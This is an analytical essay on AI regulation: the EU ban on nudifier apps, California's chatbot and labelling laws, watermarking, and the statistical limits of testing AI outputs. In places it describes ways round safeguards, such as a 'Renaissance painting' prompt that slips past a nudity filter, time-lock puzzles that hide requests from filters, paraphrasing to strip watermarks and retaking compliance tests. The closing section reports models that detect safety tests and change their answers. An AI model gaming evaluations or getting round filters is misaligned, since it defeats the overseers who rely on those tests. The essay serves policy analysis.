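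Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis checked how ten of the most popular sites handled this by uploading a photorealistic, AI-generated image of a woman to each. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises WIRED's account of the audit, reports that eight sites removed items of clothing and six undressed the figure completely without payment. The sites relied on a checkbox where users confirm that they have consent.

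The woman in the test did not exist, so the resulting images did not show an identifiable person and were not themselves forbidden. The test is still good evidence about the safeguards. Nobody could have consented, so a site that reliably collected consent would have stopped the upload.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries when the ban took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) puts their combined October traffic at more than 38 million visits, over six million of them from the EU. The tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. These sites breach the ban on almost any reading, so the difficulty is getting them to obey it, and softer or stricter wording would have made little difference.

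### A hosted image model with filters

The wording matters much more for a general image model that its developer runs on its own servers, as xAI does with Grok. After January 2026, no developer of a photo editor can plausibly claim it did not foresee requests for nude images of real people. Users also need no technical modification, since they only type a prompt. The case therefore depends on whether the forbidden images are reproducible despite the filters and, if so, whether the safeguards are adequate.

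EDRi argues that a developer should not be liable merely because outsiders can "jailbreak" a general-purpose system, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Paragraph 1a largely meets this objection, because under it a jailbreak alone does not show that the safeguards were inadequate. But recital 12 requires developers to account for reasonably foreseeable ways around their safeguards. If users commonly get past a filter by asking for a "Renaissance painting" with a real woman's face and body, the developer has to test for that trick. A new method that took an expert weeks to find is not reasonably foreseeable, at least until someone reports it.

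A developer that hosts its own model can also act on such a report by reading the prompts, blocking the method for every user the same day and suspending accounts. Recital 12 suggests that developers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. A company that ignored hundreds of complaints would struggle to defend its safeguards, even if they had been the best available at launch.

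EDRi also worries that the ban will encourage over-filtering that affects sexual health information, sex workers, research and consensual adult expression. This worry is harder to dismiss. The regulation is meant to protect some lawful uses, and recital 12 mentions virtual clothes fitting and simulated mammograms. But a developer can block all such uses without breaching Article 5, whereas blocking too little risks the Act's highest fines. China's national standard, by contrast, also limits over-refusal.

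### An open-weight model

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer can't watch for abuse of downloaded copies, suspend their users or add a filter to them. Users can also delete any separate filter that came with the model.

The regulation does not define the crucial phrase "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs would presumably count, but deleting one line of code that switches on a filter presumably would not. In that case, a developer could not rely on the filter alone and would need safeguards that are harder to remove, such as keeping sexual images out of the training data. Small add-on files that change what a model can draw fall between these extremes, because one person has to train the add-on but others can then install it in minutes.

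Some publicly available tools can undress people in images without being modified. In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described a European watchdog's tests on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Now that the ban applies, anyone who offers such a tool in the EU would need to point to adequate safeguards. An open-source licence does not remove this requirement, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

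The developer of the underlying model may have a better argument. Article 5 bans AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market. The legislators evidently considered such releases, since Recital 12 mentions "open-source releases" when discussing how a developer should correct misuse, but the recital still refers to systems.

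Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026) recommended that the rules also cover "gateway" sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway site shows a named person's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app, but generates no images itself. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on such pages. As worded, the ban covers the app but not a page that merely links to it.

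### The first days of enforcement

The Commission first turned to the companies that help people find the apps. On 2 December, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It asked how they had assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, but they give the Commission some influence over apps whose developers are hard to reach, because people reach those apps mainly through app stores and search engines.

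National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. The AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, as well as most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would therefore handle a repeat of the Grok scandal. A national authority would usually handle a small undressing site that uses someone else's model. Austria had not yet named its authority when the ban took effect, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

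The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which some operators might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the app would hurt them more, if the authority could enforce it.

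The Commission has also published draft guidelines on the ban, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until it finishes them, developers have no settled official guidance on what counts as adequate.

### California's ban on what a chatbot could do

California's AB 1064, a bill on companion chatbots that the legislature passed in September 2025, had no clause on safeguards. Under the bill, a company could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or the child's safety.

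AB 1064 was stricter than an ordinary outcome guarantee, because a company could have breached it merely by offering a chatbot capable of giving a harmful answer. Almost every large language model is capable of encouraging an eating disorder in some conversation, and nobody can prove that a model will never do so. The word "foreseeably" in the bill would have excluded only failures that a company could not have anticipated. The bill might even have penalised careful testing, because a company that found one such answer in ten million conversations would then have known that its chatbot could give one.

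A court might have narrowed the bill by reading "foreseeably capable" as "likely to do so in ordinary use by a child". But the text did not clearly require that reading, and a company deciding whether to admit teenagers would have had to consider the stricter one. If the legislature had taken the approach the EU later took, the bill would have covered only reproducible failures in chatbots without adequate safeguards, and the company with one bad answer in ten million would have had a strong defence.

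Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but feared that its broad restrictions could unintentionally stop minors from using conversational AI at all, when he thought they needed to learn to use it safely. Technology trade groups had made a similar objection. The bill's supporters, led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, saw the bill as a condition for selling to children, which a company could meet by making its chatbot safe. That reasoning works for a toy with a loose part that a child might swallow, because the manufacturer can fix the part, but it works less well for a chatbot, because the developer can only make harmful answers rarer.

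The dispute continued in 2026. In January, Common Sense Media and OpenAI combined the ballot measures each had proposed on children's use of AI. The joint version included age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. It is easier for an outsider to check for these than to check that a chatbot is incapable of causing harm.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, which regulates the same chatbots differently. To let a companion chatbot talk to users, a company must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take "reasonable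 measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 thus mostly imposes a process duty, with a best-efforts duty for sexual content. Suppose a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to self-harm even though the company has filters and a crisis message. The conversation itself would have been strong evidence of a breach under AB 1064, but under SB 243 the family also has to show that the company failed to maintain the required protocol. If the family shows this and the breach injured the child, it can claim the greater of its actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

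The word "preventing" leaves some room for a stricter reading. A family could argue that a protocol is not "for preventing" harmful output if it fails in hundreds of conversations. The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it sets no limit on how often the protocol may fail. As signed, it requires companies to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year from July 2027 how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many times the chatbot said something harmful.

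## How do three legal systems require AI content to be labelled?

Since August 2026, the EU, China and California have all required developers to mark AI-generated content so that people or software can recognise it. A strict duty is more realistic here than for most properties of output, because a developer can add a mark to every output with ordinary software, whereas a filter against nude images, for example, has to cope with whatever users type. It is harder to make the mark last when people crop, copy or rewrite the content. China's rules specify even the height of the label's letters but do not require developers to make the label survive editing. The EU and California require durable marks, but only as far as technically feasible.

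### What each law requires

| | EU: AI Act, Article 50(2) | China: labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | California: SB 942, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Ensure" that outputs are marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as AI-generated, by means that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable | Put a visible label on content that could mislead the public, and a label in the file's metadata | Include a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and offer a free tool that reads it |
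| Qualifier | "As far as this is technically feasible", considering the type of content, cost and the state of the art | None, but users can ask for content without the visible label | "To the extent it is technically feasible" |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
| Who must comply | Providers of AI systems that generate such content | Companies offering generative services to the public, and platforms that distribute content | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California |
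| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, with amendments from 30 September |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Left to other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |

Article 50(2) consists of an apparent guarantee followed by a best-efforts duty. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes both. The first sentence says, without qualification, that providers "shall ensure" that outputs are marked and detectable. The second requires the technical methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but qualifies this duty by feasibility and cost. On a literal reading, a provider is in breach if an image leaves its system unmarked, however careful it was, but has a defence if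 the image's mark disappears in a screenshot and no better mark was feasible.

The EU leaves most visible labelling to the organisations that use AI systems. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that lighter rules apply to artistic works and text under human editorial control.

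China's labelling duty is the most specific. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires both a visible label and one in the file's metadata. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out the details. This standard is mandatory, unlike the recommended one that sets pass marks for forbidden content. A label on an image must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent with a word for "generated" or "synthesised", and the height of its letters must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio label can be spoken or use the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

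A Chinese service may leave out the visible label if a user asks, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the service keeps a log for at least six months. The service must still include the metadata label. The measures set no fines of their own, but a company seeking to launch a service has to submit material on its labelling when it files its algorithm.

California has changed its law twice since passing it in 2024. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed the start from January to August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that from 2 August, developers had to include a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one. On 30 September an urgent amendment, SB 1000, removed the duty to offer a visible disclosure, along with the threshold that had limited the law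 to systems with more than a million monthly users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reports that State Senator Becker, who wrote both the original law and SB 1000, argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. It lists no opponents of SB 1000.

Before SB 1000, a developer had to include details such as its name and the date as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 drops "reasonable" and applies "technically feasible" to the whole disclosure (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). A developer may therefore find it harder to use cost as a defence in California than in the EU, where the Act explicitly mentions cost.

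The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code for developers call California's and the EU's rules "aligned" in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which is broadly true of images, audio and video, but not of text. Suppose a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller in a 60-word answer. California's law does not cover the answer. In China, the service would have to label the text or keep a notice on the screen. The EU's Article 50(2) covers text of any length, but the EU's code exempts "very short text" from watermarking.

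### How the marks work and how to test them

A visible label is the easiest mark to check, because an inspector needs only a sample of outputs and, for China's standard, a way to measure the letters. A visible label is also the easiest to remove, since anyone can crop a caption from the corner of a picture.

China's standard requires a field called "AIGC" in the file's metadata, which is information stored alongside the content. In this field, 1 means the content is AI-generated, 2 means it may be, and 3 means someone suspects it is. The field also identifies the company and the individual item.

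A digital signature makes such a record harder to forge. The developer's software computes a short code from the content and the record, then signs it with a private key. A checker uses the matching public key to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The EU code requires a signature, but China's standard only leaves space for an optional one. A forger could therefore write a false "AIGC" record into a genuine photograph, although the measures forbid this. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where content came from. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the EU code's description of signed metadata.

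To test signed metadata, a checker needs the file and software that reads the standard. A valid signature is strong evidence of the file's origin, but a missing one proves little, because a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata.

A watermark is part of the content. In an image, it can be a pattern of changes to the pixels that are too small to see. In text, it is a slight bias in the choice of words. One common design uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves before each token (a word or part of a word), and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. The division keeps changing, so readers don't notice the bias. A detector with the key counts how many tokens came from the favoured halves. In human writing, about 50% of tokens come from those halves by chance.

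Suppose the watermark raises that share to 65% on average, and the detector flags any text in which it reaches 60%. If each token is an independent choice, the error rates depend heavily on length:

| Length of text | Marked texts that the detector flags | Human texts that it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens (about 30 words) | 80% | 13% |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 94% | 0.3% |
| 800 tokens (about 600 words) | 99.9% | About 1 in 100 million |

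These figures are calculations for a hypothetical watermark, but the same statistics limit any design of this kind. If a teacher used this detector to check 1,000 answers of 30 words each, all written without AI, it would wrongly flag about 130. Raising the threshold to 70% would reduce these false positives but miss most of the watermarked answers. Watermarks are even harder to detect in predictable text, such as a famous quotation, because the model has few alternative words to choose from.

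Paraphrasing, like shortening, makes a text harder to detect. If someone rewrites a 200-token text so that only 80 tokens still carry the bias, the share of favoured tokens falls to about 56%, and the detector's success rate drops from 94% to about 14%.

Critics of text watermarks also argue that influencing a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic is adding a watermark to future Claude models. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality and contains nothing that identifies the user. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major developers, the drafters set the cut-off for short texts at 200 tokens. Neither Anthropic nor Bontcheva is neutral, but a small bias in word choice spread over hundreds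 of words is plausibly hard for a reader to notice.

A tester cannot check a watermark from the output alone. The developer usually keeps the key secret, because anyone who had it could remove the watermark or forge it on human work. A regulator therefore has to rely on the developer's own detector, which it can test fairly by submitting content of known origin, including human work and the output of other companies' models.

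### Why survival is harder to promise than presence

To check whether a service marks its output, a regulator can open an account, generate a few hundred images and inspect every file. The choice of prompts matters less than in a test for harmful answers, because marking does not depend on what the image shows. A developer might have forgotten to mark images that leave the system by one route, such as an export button or the interface for business customers, but the regulator can list those routes and try each one.

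Labels can be lost when other people edit or share the content. Suppose a user generates a picture of a flooded street, takes a screenshot, crops it and posts it as news. The screenshot removes the metadata, and the crop removes the caption. Only a watermark could remain, and it would have to survive both the crop and the social network's compression. Becker told the Assembly committee that some marking methods could not yet withstand compression, added noise, changes of file type or deliberate spoofing. IPTC says that no existing technique meets all four of the EU's requirements. A developer can strengthen the watermark or make the detector more sensitive, but a stronger watermark is more likely to spoil the picture, and a more sensitive detector raises more false alarms.

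In the flooded street example, China also places a duty on platforms. A social network must check each upload for the metadata label. If it finds a label marking the content as AI-generated, it adds a prominent notice. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the notice says that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds neither but detects other traces of AI, the notice must say that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. This last rule could cover the cropped screenshot, but only if the platform detects traces of AI in it.

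California also requires large platforms to read information about where content came from, if that information follows widely adopted standards. The EU code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata.

As with filters, someone who downloads an image model may be able to delete the code that adds the mark. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, California's law requires the developer to end the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. The developer has no duty to look for such cases. The EU code encourages developers to build the watermark into the model itself. For open-source models, it accepts a note in the documentation advising users not to strip the metadata.

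### What the EU code commits developers to

Six independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, and uses "will" for measures that a signatory must take and "encouraged" or "may" for the rest. A signatory must generally add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* attributes this layered approach to the lack of any single technique that meets all four requirements.

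That exemption for short text may be vulnerable to legal challenge. The first sentence of Article 50(2) makes no exception for length, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer relying on the exemption would have to argue that a short answer cannot be reliably marked at all, and that the phrase "limitations of various types of content" in the second sentence also qualifies the duty in the first.

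The code defines the Act's four adjectives in practical terms. Marks are *effective* if people can get a detection result and understand it. They are *reliable* if the detector has low error rates on both marked and unmarked content. They are *robust* if they withstand ordinary processing, including cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning. The developer must also test them against deliberate attacks. For marks to be *interoperable*, a checker should not have to try every company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to provide a shared detector, a public signpost in the content or a similar solution.

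None of these commitments sets a threshold for success, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum share of watermarks that must survive cropping. Until the field has recognised benchmarks, signatories test their marks against internal benchmarks before release and regularly afterwards, and the authorities can review the results. Developers therefore choose their own measure of success, much as they set their own limits on systemic risk.

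Outsiders have a better chance of challenging the choice here, however, because signatories must provide a detector and let researchers, journalists and regulators use it for free. A university could generate 1,000 images, crop them, run the detector and publish the share it still detects, without asking the developer for its records. Text is harder to test this way because signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts for as long as those detectors remain less reliable.

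By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for developers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, although Meta had not signed the code for general-purpose models. The total is a poor measure of how much AI content is marked, because the signatories range from OpenAI to Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. Cooperation between large developers may matter more than the number of signatories. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on transparency tools, which include its SynthID watermark.

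Neither xAI nor the image generator Midjourney was on the Commission's list. Article 50(2) still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU. Jarovsky points out that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December.

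## Can anyone verify a promise about every output?

A few hundred sample files can show whether a service labels its images, but no comparable check can confirm that a general-purpose model will never recommend a dangerous dose or give a forbidden political answer. A single bad answer disproves such a promise, and the model might give one on the next prompt however many good answers came before. Testing can establish an upper bound on how often a model fails, as long as the tests resemble real use. Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for properties that engineers can define exactly, such as whether a program crashes.

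### The rule of three

Suppose a tester asks a model 3,000 questions and finds no bad answers. A model that fails on a share *p* of all questions has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing any one of them, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* in a row. If the failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of passing all 3,000 would be about 5%, and it would be lower still at any higher failure rate. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.1%.

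The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The ceiling on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A 0.1% ceiling requires exactly 2,995 clean tests, according to the documentation for *reliability*, a software library for engineers.

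| Tests without a failure | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written mainly for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. The model in the example may fail much less often than its ceiling, or never. But 3,000 clean tests can't distinguish a perfect model from one that will fail hundreds of thousands of times in a billion answers.

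More tests lower the ceiling, but someone has to mark the answers. A doctor who needs two minutes per answer would take 100,000 hours to mark three million, which is more than 50 years of full-time work. Software is faster but also makes mistakes. If it misses half of the bad answers, the ceiling doubles.

### Why attackers, updates and new uses break the rule

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, explains that the rule requires independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. To support a promise about real use, the test questions must also be a random sample of what people will ask. A laboratory can nearly meet these conditions when it tests a batch of identical brake pads, but the conditions rarely hold for long with a general-purpose model.

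The probability of failure changes whenever the developer retrains the model, replaces a filter or connects the model to a search engine. Strictly, the tester then has to start testing again from the beginning. The probability also changes when people put the model to a new use. If a developer tests a model on office workers' questions and a hospital then builds it into a service for patients, the 3,000 clean answers don't show how often the model will fail on patients' questions.

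Tests may also be less independent than they look. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 100. The ceiling on the failure rate is then 3% instead of 0.1%.

Attackers cause the most trouble, because they search for prompts that make a model fail instead of choosing prompts at random. For example, a strange phrase might make a model ignore its training, but ordinary users might type it only once in every hundred million prompts. A random test of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, while a billion ordinary prompts would include it about ten times. If someone posted the phrase on a forum and 50,000 people tried it, the model would fail tens of thousands of times, even though the developer had changed nothing.

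Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A failure rate that seems tolerable for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined user can get.

### What a 90% pass mark establishes

A law that accepts some failures doesn't require anyone to prove that a system never fails. China's national standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets a 90% pass mark on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Whether a service passes still depends partly on which questions are sampled. The table shows the chance of passing for services with different true rates of acceptable answers, assuming the questions are drawn independently from a large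 pool.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes a single test | Passes at least one of three tests | Passes at least one of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 8% | 24% |
| 90% | 53% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A single test separates an 88% service from a 92% service well, but a service exactly at the threshold would pass only about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, not 900.

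Retaking the test gives a weak service more chances to pass, and the standard's instructions for this test set no limit on retakes. A developer with an 88% service could draw ten fresh samples and submit the best result, and would have about a one in four chance of passing. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself or by requiring the developer to report every attempt.

The Chinese test changes these figures somewhat because a service must pass both a sample marked by people and a sample marked by software. If the two results were independent and the markers equally accurate, a 90% service would pass both only 28% of the time. But both samples come from the same bank of questions, so the results will tend to agree.

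The bank may also hold as few as 2,000 questions, in which case a sample of 1,000 is half of it. If a model always answers the same 88% of those 2,000 questions acceptably, its chance of passing a single test is only about 0.4%. This makes the test more precise than the table suggests, but only as a measure of how the model answers the questions in the bank.

The more closely the bank matches other questions, the better the score predicts how the model will handle them. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 98% of questions in standard Chinese but only 60% of those that use slang to disguise a forbidden subject. If slang questions make up 5% of the bank, the model scores about 96%. If half of the real users who ask about forbidden subjects use slang, the model answers only 79% of their questions acceptably, and a larger sample from the same bank would not reveal the gap.

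The standard calls for monthly updates to the bank of test questions. These updates help if the assessor adds phrases that people have started to use. They help less if the developer also trains the model on the bank, and the standard lists a bank of risky test questions among the tools for improving a model.

### Must a language model make things up?

Some critics of accuracy rules, including several who objected to China's 2023 draft, argued that false answers are unavoidable. A mathematical result supports only a narrow version of this claim. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a certain kind of model must state falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

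The model in question is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the result, called a base model, tends to be calibrated.

Birthdays show how the argument works, because no rule lets a model calculate one person's birthday from other people's:

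1. Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once.
2. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of one-off items in a sample is close to the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of further true statements would therefore concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.
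3. A calibrated model imitates this pattern, so about 20% of the birthdays it produces belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen.
4. For each of these people, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, and the model has no information to choose between them. Almost all of these statements will be false.

Kalai and Vempala did not include questions from users, or the option of answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. In their version, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

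error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *s* at 20%, *m* at 364, *N* at 100 million and *δ* at zero, the minimum error rate is 18%.

The bound applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts. It does not cover arithmetic, and it gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training text. The maximum dose of a common painkiller is such a fact, so a developer could not cite the theorem to excuse the answer that gave a toddler ten times the safe amount. A dose that appears in only one case report on a rare disease would be closer to the arbitrary facts the bound covers, such as a person's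 birthday.

Kalai and Vempala also needed to assume regularity, meaning that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, notes that without a further assumption of this kind, one version of the bound no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

### Answering "I don't know"

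Both papers reject the conclusion that false answers are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never makes anything up. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers everything else with "I don't know". This system isn't calibrated, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Models also become less calibrated after the first stage of training, when developers train them further to be helpful and accurate.

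Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that finished models still guess because most tests reward guessing. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, if a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer that wants a high score therefore has a reason to train its model to guess.

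One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average. This would discourage guessing, but a model could still be confident and wrong.

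For a legislature, the database example is a better guide than the theorem. A developer can guarantee truthful answers if it may refuse enough questions, and without a limit on refusals, it has a reason to refuse many. But a system that answers only a fixed list of questions is no longer general-purpose. In the painkiller example, a pharmacy could restrict its chatbot to 500 answers approved by a pharmacist. It could then promise that customers would never see any other text, but the chatbot might still give the answer for adults to a parent who had asked about a toddler.

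### The limits of filters

A developer could also use a filter to block bad outputs, or the prompts that lead to them, instead of restricting the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient filter can do this for every possible model.

Their argument about prompts uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a fixed amount of computing. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model does enough computing to solve the puzzle and obey the request. The filter has to use much less computing than the model, so it can't solve the puzzle in time or tell the prompt from an innocent one, and it can't block the harmful prompt without blocking innocent ones too.

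Filtering the output gives the filter more information, but Ball and colleagues showed that this can fail too. They constructed a model whose harmful answers look exactly like harmless ones to any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. The proof applies where harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

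These results depend on standard but unproved assumptions in cryptography, and on models built to misbehave. Ball and colleagues accept that such a model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The results are a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but they don't show that filters are useless for the models people actually use, or that a particular filter fails often.

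The theorem about outputs is also weakest where harm is easy to see. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful. Graphic violence comes close to this. The intimate images banned by the EU are harder to filter, because software may be able to detect a naked body, but nothing in the picture shows whether the person is real or consented.

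### One question right, its neighbour wrong

By late 2026, the best models made few mistakes on simple questions, but they still made some in places a tester could easily miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The questions came in families of four that required the same skill and differed only in details. Each model answered every question six times, and the results were used to estimate its consistency.

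The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, dropped from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on single tries but 29 points behind on whole families.

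If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly, it would have completed only about 70% of the families. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. This helps most users, but a tester with a limited question bank may miss those questions. Failing one question was also only a weak sign that a model would fail others in the same family. In one family about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. A regulator whose bank contained only one of those three would have concluded that the models had the skill.

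Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the 86% does not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Volunteers working alone also made mistakes, correctly answering about 91% of the original questions, one from each family. The study is stronger evidence on consistency, because it shows how much a score based on one try per question can miss.

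In a recent study, Kelly and colleagues also looked at guessing, and found that models declined to commit to a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong answers. Models from Anthropic expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study did not measure how often models expressed doubt when they answered correctly, so users can't yet treat doubt as a reliable warning.

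### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, an assumption that has become less safe. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers the tester expects. Small inconsistencies, such as a simulated tool that returns unrealistic data, can be enough to reveal the test.

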